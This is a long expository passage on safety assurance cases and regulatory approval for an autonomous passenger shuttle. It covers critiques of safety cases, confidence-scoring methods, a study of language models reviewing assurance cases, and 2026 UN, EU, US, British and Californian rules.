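A reviewer raised all three doubts, which the company might never have raised itself. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that a case written to show safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Suppose the shuttle case's author has an empty circle in the diagram beneath "the detector works at dusk", and a deadline on Friday. Even an honest author will look for a report to fill the circle and probably stop after finding one. The reader then sees pages of supporting evidence, with nothing to show which tests nobody thought to run.

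The criticism applies to the task of showing that the shuttle is safe, so working harder at it doesn't remove the problem and may just produce a more persuasive case. Hazard analysis gives engineers the opposite task, working out how the shuttle could hurt someone.

The Nimrod Review documents the best-known example of a safety case failing in practice. It was an independent British review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and its crew in Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but the review found that producing it had become a paperwork exercise. A safety case like that can be worse than none, because people who might have looked for hazards assume that somebody already has.

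Supporters of assurance cases have taken the criticism seriously. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against a "box-ticking" safety culture. It also asks engineers to look for evidence against their claims, particularly those they wrote down before having any support, because such claims can become self-fulfilling.

Another reply is eliminative argumentation, in which the person writing the case starts with "the shuttle is unsafe" and tries to refute every reason for believing it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to do this within that method. Starting from doubt gives the writer a better task, but refuting every listed reason establishes safety only if the list is complete. A writer who wants the service to open can also pick reasons that are easy to refute.

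Independent reviewers didn't build the system and have no attachment to the argument. But they usually know less about the system than its developers do, and they may see only what the developers chose to include in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors can commission their own analyses, which could produce new evidence and change the case. The shuttle's reviewer should therefore have the raw test logs and a budget for track tests.

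Separating author from assessor also takes the decision to accept the argument away from its author. The author of the shuttle's case would have to satisfy someone who has the authority to reject it and whose fee and future work don't depend on the outcome. If the company can overrule or replace the assessor whenever it dislikes a finding, the company still makes the decision. These measures probably reduce confirmation bias a good deal where outsiders have real power, but very little elsewhere.

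### Evidence on whether assurance cases work

There is little empirical evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. NASA sponsored two reviews by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. The first (2015) classified twelve example uses from a range of industries and surveyed ways of evaluating cases. The second, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), examined what success would mean. The twelve examples show that organisations find a use for assurance cases, but researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without them to learn whether they prevent accidents. Serious accidents are too rare for a small comparison to show much.

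There is better evidence that bad arguments get through. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments and used the fallacies they found to build a taxonomy for reviewers. So writing an argument down doesn't stop people from reasoning badly, but it makes mistakes easier for someone else to catch than when the reasoning exists only in an engineer's head.

### Putting a number on the argument

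Some researchers calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the parts beneath it. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such methods. They altered the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from every method. They also found that inventors usually supported their methods with an example that gave a believable answer instead of a controlled experiment or historical study.

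One example is an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, one method of scoring the argument gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. With 0.01% confidence that the list is complete, it still gives 86.4%, so near-certainty that hazards are missing lowers the result by only about three percentage points. Methods that average confidence in the supporting claims have a different problem. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

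Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that these methods try to judge an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would reject the argument with the hopeless hazard list before calculating anything. Their own method would give 76.5% for the original example and 0.009% for the altered one, which is much more sensible. They also reply that each smaller claim in the splitting example would deserve less confidence, which is true, but somebody has to notice this and lower the numbers.

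Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their own earlier methods for general use. One of these multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, so twenty claims at 95% gave an overall confidence of 36%, and deleting ten of them raised it to 60%. Their new method treats claims that cover separate parts of the problem differently from claims that support the same point in different ways. The inputs are still people's judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby use the results mainly to compare arguments and find weak parts.

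A reviewer shouldn't accept such a calculation as the sole basis for the shuttle's 90% prior, because an error of a few percentage points in that prior can make test driving appear unnecessary.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review assurance cases. They used four published cases, plus a fifth as a worked example in some prompts. The five covered three automotive systems, a drug infusion pump and a messaging server, and had 24 to 76 elements each. Four models reviewed the four cases against each of the GSN standard's four criteria, using three kinds of prompt and five runs per prompt, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher scored all of them for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. The table shows average scores, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

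| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The averages hide a difference between informativeness and usefulness. With the worked example, DeepSeek-R1's reviews explained their points well, scoring about 1.2 for informativeness, but the points were often not much help to the case's author, and the usefulness score was worse, at 2.7.

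The models found real problems. DeepSeek-R1 identified that nothing supported the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overinfusion, and GPT-4.1 found every duplicated label in the same case. But all four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or missed unfinished claims. Gemini reported that a claim about underinfusion had no evidence when it did, apparently because another claim had the same label. The models also criticised references to documents they did not have. When they rated the quality of the cases, they agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict.

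These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how a model would perform today. The study also had no list of the real flaws, so it can't show what share of them any model found. The shuttle company could measure this by planting 20 faults in a copy of its case. A model that found 18 would have detected 90% of them, though its true detection rate for faults of that kind could be as low as 68%.

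A language model could do much of the first review, including checking for missing evidence and inconsistent wording, and could suggest defeaters for people to investigate. Conventional software can already check some of the argument's structure more reliably. If nobody has tested how the shuttle brakes in the wet, no reviewer, human or machine, can discover from documents alone that it brakes badly. A model also can't replace the person who accepts a residual risk and is accountable for that decision.

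### Warning signs of overclaiming

A reader with only an hour to spend on an assurance case could look for these signs:

- The conclusion uses broader words than the evidence, such as "pedestrians" when the tests used adult dummies in daylight.
- The test reports are for a different software release, or don't identify one.
- The case cites a lack of accidents without giving the distance driven or explaining how the company would have heard about them.
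- Every defeater on file is closed, and none of them led to a change in the vehicle or the claim.
- An assumption of use has no named person responsible for keeping it true.
- The same test report appears under several claims, and the summary counts it as several pieces of evidence.
- The whole argument has a confidence percentage, but nobody can explain where the inputs came from.
- The independent reviewer saw only a summary, or the company won't release the reviewer's full comments.
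- The case is dated after the decision that it was supposed to inform.

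## Certification and type approval

Even if the shuttle company raises its braking threshold, limits the service to daylight and satisfies its independent reviewer, it can't call the shuttle certified, because the reviewer has given an opinion. A certificate is a finding by a named body that the shuttle meets named requirements, and it has legal effect.

A favorable review of an assurance case may impress a city council or an insurer, but in Europe it doesn't allow a company to sell its vehicles. Regulations also give the company less control over what it has to show, because it could leave pedestrians out of a top claim it wrote itself but can't remove a requirement from a regulation.

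How much evidence a certificate adds depends on what the approval authority did before issuing it. Suppose a company submits a braking report for an autonomous shuttle. If the authority's engineers read the report and agreed with it, the certificate adds a second opinion on the same measurements. If they measured the stopping distance of a fully loaded shuttle on a wet track themselves, it adds new measurements. An assurance case that lists both the report and the certificate as evidence may count one test twice, so the company should record which tests the authority ran itself.

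Whatever the authority did, its certificate doesn't cover hazards that the requirements omit, or particular streets such as the one past the school.

### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. In March, Japan's representative had said that the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The remark appears in minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

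A manufacturer would work through the rules roughly as follows.

1. It sets up a safety management system, which auditors from inside and outside the company check periodically. An auditor can easily confirm that a hazard log exists, but needs judgement to decide whether staff would act on it. Official guidance may encourage the easier check. One July 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would drop the word "effective" from a passage on communication channels and refer only to their existence.
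2. It shows that its test environments are credible, including its simulators. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that authorities would evaluate whether the environments are suitable and could require demonstrations or further tests. An authority might have to decide whether a simulator that overestimates wet-road braking by 5% is good enough for scenarios near a school.
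3. It writes a safety case arguing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
4. An authority assesses the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. People can disagree about whether a child in a carnival costume is reasonably foreseeable.
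5. It equips each vehicle to record safety-related data, protect the records from tampering and release them through an electronic interface in a standard format. This is probably the easiest part to check, because an inspector can plug in a reader.
6. After deployment, it monitors the vehicles, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authority.

The draft's requirements for driving are qualitative. Sidley quotes one, that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". To apply it, an assessor has to decide what caused a collision, for example when a shuttle brakes sharply for a plastic bag and a cyclist rides into the back of it. Another requirement, that the system immediately tell a user whether an attempt to activate it succeeded, is much easier to test. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft, so the shuttle company can't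 cite the UN rules as the source of its limit of one injury collision per million kilometres and would have to justify the limit itself.

The concept of a competent and careful driver leaves even more room for judgement. Under another July proposal for the guidance, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach would be presumed better. Manufacturers could, for example, compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly.

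Suppose a child steps out 17 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h. At that speed, a reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 15.3 metres and misses the child. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs 19.4 metres and hits the child. If the shuttle also hits the child, it has done worse than the first driver but perhaps no worse than the second. The manufacturer proposes the definition of a careful driver, and a half-second change in the assumed reaction time can decide whether this test counts against the shuttle.

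### Gaps in the requirements

Governments that helped write the rules are already listing problems with them. A British paper of 30 September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements that have no specific assessment provisions, as well as assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement. An approval could therefore cover a requirement even though the rules don't specify how to assess it. Anyone relying on the approval would need to know how the authority dealt with such requirements.

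Another British paper, from October, suggests possible new requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The shuttle's claim depends on a remote assistant responding within 10 seconds, so its developer shouldn't assume that approval under the present rules would cover cases where nobody responds. Those cases need their own argument and tests.

Japan has proposed reviewing how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. The concerns include the difficulty of reproducing such a system's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. A manufacturer could report a collision promptly, as the rules require, and still be unable to explain it.

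Britain has also presented initial considerations for approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, which would save authorities from reassessing the same system for every model that uses it. However, some requirements are hard to split between the ADS supplier and the vehicle manufacturer, the supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, the shuttle's ADS might work perfectly on a test vehicle with good brakes, then be installed in a heavier vehicle that needs more distance to stop. The shuttle company would therefore have to test the combination even if the ADS had been approved separately.

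The guidance meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments to the rules. A developer should therefore cite the version of each requirement it worked from, since a safety case written in 2026 could address requirements that no longer apply in 2029.

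### Two treaties and the date of entry into force

The forum voted twice because it put the same technical requirements into two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. Only the 1958 agreement provides for mutual recognition of approvals.

Under the 1958 agreement, one authority can judge the safety case, and the other countries applying the regulation then accept the vehicle. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provision on the competence of authorities also applied to those receiving an approval, Britain's representative replied that it applied only to those granting one. Mutual acceptance is efficient, but with requirements this open, one lenient authority could let a vehicle with a weak safety case into dozens of markets.

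GTR No. 26 doesn't bind a manufacturer until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, and to give written reasons if it can't. Inside Global Tech adds that a designated assessor may review the safety case, depending on the country. China's representative told the UN working group in January that China's national rule would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

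Reports conflict on when the global rules for driverless vehicles take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date at about a month after the June vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quoted a UN official who expected January 2027.

Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, according to a legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, and it will enter into force on the day of its adoption. The earliest it can enter into force is therefore the end of January 2027.

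The agreement has 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and it was unanimous. A country can still notify the UN that it won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force. Until then, no manufacturer can hold an approval under it.

### How Europe, America and aviation use the safety argument

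*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already provides a European type-approval scheme for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, as well as automated valet parking. The shuttle's 12 km route would probably qualify.

The application must describe the ODD, the acceptance criteria, the choice of test scenarios and the conditions in which the ADS requests help from a remote operator. It must also include the manufacturer's statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system against the regulation's specifications. The shuttle company's assurance case could supply most of this material, but the authority decides whether it is enough.

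The 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Unlike the UN's lane-keeping regulation, this definition doesn't specify that the human driver is competent and careful. Comparing the system with ordinary minibus drivers on similar routes therefore seems closer to the wording than comparing it with an ideal driver. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, so a developer should check the current definition before choosing a benchmark.

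The application must also list any operational measures the system needs outside the vehicle. The list would include the shuttle's remote assistants, but approval of the vehicle wouldn't establish that the operator had hired them. Under the regulation, each member state remains free to set rules for how automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which federal law requires to be specific and objective. A safety case fits badly into this system because two competent engineers can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is good enough. According to Inside Global Tech in May 2026, no federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so self-certification wouldn't cover the shuttle's pedestrian detector.

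This may change slowly. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has listed safety cases as a possible chapter, but the comment period runs until July 2027. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the UN text as regulation, although the text may influence what American regulators consider credible.

The BUILD America 250 Act includes a proposed safety-case standard for driverless trucks. The effect of such a standard depends heavily on who reviews the case. If the manufacturer alone decides whether its argument is adequate, the standard mainly forces it to write the argument down, which helps investigators after a crash. If a regulator has to accept the case before the trucks can run, the standard works more like the British offshore scheme.

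Aviation separates approval of the product from approval of the operation. An authority issues a type certificate for an aircraft design after the manufacturer has shown that it complies with each applicable requirement. Safety assessments support many of these findings of compliance, so the safety argument is spread across the requirements instead of being organized under one top-level claim. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. An airline needs a separate certificate, and the authority examines its crews, maintenance and procedures before issuing it.

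A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine on a long flight over water must reach a diversion airport on the other one. For routes beyond a set distance from such airports, the authority approves the combination of aircraft and engines, and separately approves the airline to fly those routes. Both approvals are necessary because reliable engines are of limited use if the airline neglects them, and even excellent maintenance can't correct an unsuitable design.

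The two steps still depend on each other's assumptions. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation of a flight control function. That function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about how crews would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The shuttle's 10-second response is a similar assumption, and an authority could rely on it when approving the vehicle.

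The table compares the three systems.

| | EU type approval | US self-certification | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding about the design | An approval authority | The manufacturer | An aviation authority |
| Role of the safety argument | The authority assesses it as part of the application | No federal standard requires one for an ADS | Safety assessments support findings on individual requirements |
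| What the finding covers | A vehicle type, for a specified kind of use | Conformity with the applicable federal standards | An aircraft design |
| Who regulates operation | Member states | Mostly individual states | The aviation authority, in a separate step |

### Approval as the start of an experiment

Like the shuttle company, an approval authority can't drive millions of kilometres before deciding, and it can't inspect a neural network line by line. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the European regulation doesn't resolve the resulting uncertainty within type approval, but moves it into a period of monitoring and adjustment after vehicles reach the market.

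The argument builds on Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are hard to understand. A company may keep an algorithm secret, outsiders may lack the skills to read it, or even experts may be unable to understand how a trained model works. Eriksson adds a fourth difficulty, the behaviour that emerges when a system interacts with an open physical environment. An engineer with full access to the shuttle's software still couldn't predict how teenagers would behave once they discovered that it always stops for them.

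Eriksson identifies three changes in how Europe regulates vehicles. Operational design domains limit where automated driving takes place. Scenario tests evaluate how the whole system behaves without showing how its parts work. On-road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing a vehicle and deploying it, which makes the public subjects in what Eriksson describes as a continuously extended laboratory.

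This seems largely right as a description. Type approval settles some questions, such as whether the shuttle stops for a dummy in a specified test, but not how often it will injure someone over the next ten years. It is harder to say whether regulators should have done anything else.

There is a strong case for leaving some uncertainty to monitoring after approval when the remaining flaws are rare. If a hidden flaw injures someone once every 10 million kilometres, a trial of one million kilometres has only about a 10% chance of producing such an injury. A fleet of 2,000 vehicles, each driving 100 km a day, would cover 10 million kilometres in 50 days. If regulators demanded certainty before approval, they would in practice never approve anything. Withholding approval also causes injuries if automated vehicles injure fewer people than the vehicles they replace.

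Regulators in other industries also approve products before all the risks are known. Medicines regulators continue to look for side effects after approving a drug, and aviation authorities order changes to aircraft they have already certified.

But the bargain depends on how quickly someone can act. If the company needs 30 days after the first injury to find the flaw and stop it from causing harm, 2,000 vehicles would drive another 6 million kilometres and cause 0.6 more injuries on average. A fleet of 20,000 would cause six, and the 20 shuttles would cause 0.006, though the flaw would probably take years to appear in so few vehicles. An authority that approves a design for unlimited production should therefore want a much faster way to stop it than an authority that approves a single small service.

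Eriksson's criticism is strongest on consent. A patient taking a new drug has usually agreed to take it and can read about the known side effects, but a pedestrian beside the shuttle's route hasn't agreed to any risk. Better monitoring reduces the harm to that pedestrian, who still hasn't consented. Regulators can at least publish what remains uncertain when they approve a vehicle, which would also discourage the manufacturer from presenting the approval as proof of safety.

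### What a developer may write

Before an authority decides, the developer can state only what it has done and what it believes. "We submit test report 14 as evidence for requirement X" is accurate because it identifies the evidence and the requirement without implying a decision. "Certified" is false at this stage. "Meets EU requirements" is risky even if it turns out to be true, because readers may assume an authority has agreed.

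| Situation | Accurate wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| The company has applied for EU type approval | "We have submitted this evidence against requirement X" | "EU-certified" |
| The authority has granted EU type approval | "Authority A approved vehicle type T on date D" | "Authority A has confirmed that our service is safe" |
| UN Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force | "We designed the ADS against the draft regulation" | "UN-approved" |
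| The manufacturer has self-certified in the United States | "We certify that this vehicle meets the applicable federal standards" | "Approved by NHTSA" |

Even in countries where GTR No. 26 has taken effect, calling a system "GTR-certified" would be wrong, because any legal finding would be under the national rule that incorporates it. The developer should name that rule.

After approval, the assurance case can cite the certificate as evidence that the authority found the vehicle type to conform. The citation should identify the regulation and its version, the permitted kind of use, any conditions and the software. The European regulation provides for an identification number for software that affects the approved characteristics of the ADS. Because the shuttle company replaces its software every 90 days, the certificate may cover release 1.0 while the vehicles run release 1.1. The company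 then has to establish whether the approval still applies before it describes the vehicles as approved.

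## Legal permission to operate

Even if the type approval covers release 1.1, the shuttle company may still have no right to carry passengers. It also needs legal authorisation, which is permission to use a system in a certain way and place, given by a body with the legal power to do so.

A permit exists only because someone with the power to issue it did so, and it usually stays valid even if that person misunderstood the braking report. Whether the shuttle's collision rate is above or below the limit does not depend on what anyone decides. Even a flawless safety case does not give anyone the right to run a service.

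A permitting body can also weigh factors unrelated to whether the shuttle stops for pedestrians. It might ask whether wheelchair users can board, whether the company could pay for the damage after a crash, or whether it was honest about its last crash. It can attach conditions to the permission and can withdraw it.

### Four permissions in Great Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up most of the British scheme, but its main part wasn't yet in force in June 2026. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. A driverless passenger service will then depend on four permissions.

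| Permission | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | An approval authority, in Britain the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) | Whether the vehicle design meets technical and environmental standards |
| Authorisation | The Secretary of State for Transport, a government minister | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and conditions |
| Operator licence | A body that regulations have yet to name | Whether the operator is fit to oversee journeys with nobody in charge of the vehicle |
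| Passenger permit | The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), on the minister's behalf | Whether a passenger service may run in a given area |

To be authorised, the shuttle must pass the "self-driving test". Its maker must have designed it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Engineers can estimate how often the shuttle runs a red light, but the minister decides whether that rate is acceptably low. Even if the shuttle passes the test, the Act says only that the minister "may" authorise it.

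The test applies to particular locations and circumstances, so the shuttle could pass on its 12 km route but fail in the next town. An authorisation has to specify where and when the vehicle passes the test, much as an operational design domain (ODD) does.

Legally, a vehicle doesn't travel autonomously if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. The shuttle's remote assistants only answer requests for help, so they probably don't affect its status. If the company responded to a near miss by giving each shuttle a remote supervisor with a brake button, the service might well become safer, but the shuttles would no longer be travelling autonomously in the legal sense.

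Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. This will probably be the developer or manufacturer. It must be of good repute and good financial standing, which technical tests such as braking tests cannot establish. The licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. One company can fill both roles.

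Under the Act, it will be an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. A company could commit this offence on its shuttle's first trip even with excellent evidence that the shuttle is safer than a human driver. If a vehicle used unlawfully in this way causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

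The minister can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation on much weaker evidence than an engineer would need to reject the safety claim. One traffic infraction is legally sufficient for either, and a suspicion is enough for a suspension while the minister investigates. If the shuttle runs one red light out of many thousands, the company could lose its service the same day, even though that one failure is little evidence about the shuttle's injury rate.

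### Passenger permits and local consent

The passenger permit is the one part of the new scheme that companies can already use. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the permit rules came into force on 15 May 2026 and allow trials without a safety driver. The government is using the rules for small pilot services before the rest of the Act takes effect.

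*Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, leaves the assessment of whether a vehicle can drive itself to the VCA rather than the permit process. During the pilot period, vehicles that the VCA finds able to drive themselves safely are listed under a 2018 law instead of being authorised. The government expects permit conditions to focus eventually on passenger matters such as safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality, but for now permit holders have wider duties, which can include maintaining vehicles and updating software.

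A service that resembles a taxi or private hire service needs the local licensing authority's consent. One that resembles a bus service needs the franchising body's consent if the area has a bus franchising scheme. The shuttle is probably bus-like because it runs between fixed stops. If so, no local body could veto it in a town without franchising, although DVSA would still consult traffic authorities that the service was likely to affect substantially.

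A consenting authority has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A valid refusal ends the application, and the legislation provides no specific right of appeal. Neither consent nor refusal is therefore evidence about the vehicle, because an authority can refuse a service that has a faultless safety case, or be treated as consenting because it missed the deadline.

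The guidance suggests that authorities consider local transport plans, vehicles cruising empty between trips, parking and support for accessibility. It says they are not required to assess whether the vehicle can drive itself safely, but in practice they may not want to leave that entirely to the VCA. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists road danger among the criteria for consent, alongside congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and interaction with emergency services. The Assembly's transport committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would necessarily hold on London's roads. This doubt is reasonable because Waymo's results differ so much between cities, and a developer should expect local officials to raise it.

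The new scheme has had little use in London so far. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026, but under private hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the seat who is legally responsible for the journey. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* quoted Transport for London, the city's transport authority, as saying that no operator had yet begun the approval process for fully autonomous vehicles.

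London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants a cap on the number of robotaxis, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Transport for London can consent to a driverless service or refuse it, but can't license or manage it. To limit a service to 50 vehicles, for example, it would have to persuade the applicant to agree before the formal request arrived, after which it could only accept or reject the whole proposal. Such a limit might have nothing to do with collisions, since 5,000 robotaxis would affect traffic very differently from 50 equally safe ones.

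### A safety standard without a number

The Act requires the minister to have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets a minimum standard equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers, and gives ten principles. Several are behaviours that an examiner could observe, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather.

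One of the principles is that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which supports giving the shuttle a separate limit on pedestrian injuries. Another is that comparisons with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A comparison with all minibus drivers wouldn't meet this principle, because it would include tired ones.

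Some respondents had asked for a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department left one out for these reasons:

- Small British trials won't produce enough data in the short to medium term for a statistically significant result.
- Risk varies between types of road, and local collision records aren't always reliable enough to provide a benchmark.
- Collision statistics arrive after the event, so the minister wouldn't have them when deciding on an authorisation.

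The shuttle's 1,000-day trial shows that the statistical point is correct. But without a numerical threshold, a company that fails has no clear way to tell by how much, and two ministers could apply different standards. As with the UN rules, the shuttle company still has to justify its own collision limit.

The department's reasoning also depends on the assumption that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers. A reviewer should challenge this. The assumption is plausible for people, because someone who spots ten children at the kerb will almost certainly spot the eleventh, whatever the child is wearing. A neural network might detect the first ten and miss the eleventh because of a carnival costume. Observed behaviour is therefore good evidence of how the shuttle drives in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence about rare failures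 that no human driver would have.

techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from a technology industry body, supports building the principles on behaviours instead of numerical targets, but asks for further guidance on applying them. Its members would have to meet any target, so its support isn't surprising.

The principles are still a draft. The consultation was due to run until September, and by October the department was moving on to analysing the responses. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would present the final statement in 2027. Both Houses must approve it, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until they do. A developer writing a case now can use the ten principles as a checklist, but shouldn't describe its vehicle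 as meeting them.

### California's three stages

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes three stages. A manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, then applies for commercial deployment. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

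At the trial's rate of 3,000 km a day, the shuttle fleet would cover 50,000 miles in 27 days. That is far too little driving to establish a low injury rate, but it gives the company time to find common faults, such as a tendency to stall at roundabouts. The 50,000-mile threshold works best as a minimum amount of experience, and the company shouldn't cite meeting it as proof of safety.

The shuttle's weight also matters. If its maximum loaded weight were 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, it could carry members of the public only under an exception for small buses. To qualify, it would have to be rated below 14,001 pounds and designed for no more than 15 people, and a public body or university would have to run the service or be a partner in it. Two shuttles of different weights could therefore need different business arrangements even if their driving software were identical.

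Applicants for driverless testing must also submit a comprehensive description of their safety case, covering functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it doesn't require all the supporting evidence because that evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The applicant must instead explain how its evidence supports the case. The department also recognises that no overarching standard exists for automated driving, so each applicant must identify the standards and methods it used.

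This is a practical choice for a state agency, but it limits what the permit can show. An official reading the shuttle's description could notice that it didn't address wet roads, but couldn't discover that the detector missed five of 50 children at dusk unless the company mentioned it. The department can consult outside experts and request more information, so the strength of its review depends on how often it does.

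It also dropped a proposal that manufacturers submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change, after commenters said that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome. Manufacturers provide the description when they apply for a permit or for certain changes to it, or when the department asks. The description on file of the shuttle's safety case could therefore be several releases old.

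The department has stopped collecting reports of every disengagement, which it believes offered no meaningful safety insight. Manufacturers instead report cases where a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. This should remove many harmless events from the figures, but someone at the company has to classify each takeover as a failure or a precaution. A reviewer should ask to see how they do it.

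In California, the department can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which it operates, rather than only granting or refusing permission outright. For the shuttle, it could ban evening service and let daytime service continue. The police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation.

### Permission to drive and permission to carry passengers

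Two California agencies must each give approval before a driverless car can carry paying passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and in what conditions the vehicle may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers, decides whether the company may sell rides.

Waymo needed approval from both the DMV and the Commission to sell rides in a larger area. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved the larger driving area, which included San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle called the Ojai. Sixty-eight days later, Waymo filed *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), asking the Commission to approve an updated Passenger Safety Plan. The change would take effect only when the Commission's staff approved it in writing, and anyone could file a protest within 20 days. For an earlier expansion, the Commission's approval came 45 days after the DMV's.

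The plan describes how riders learn to use the service, how they ask for urgent help, and how staff respond when something goes wrong on a trip. A collision claim hardly covers these matters. A shuttle could drive perfectly while a passenger had a heart attack and nobody answered the call button. The DMV's approval would provide little reassurance about the response to such an emergency, so the shuttle company would need separate evidence and a separate permission.

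### Losing permission over candour

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, but let the company continue testing with safety drivers.

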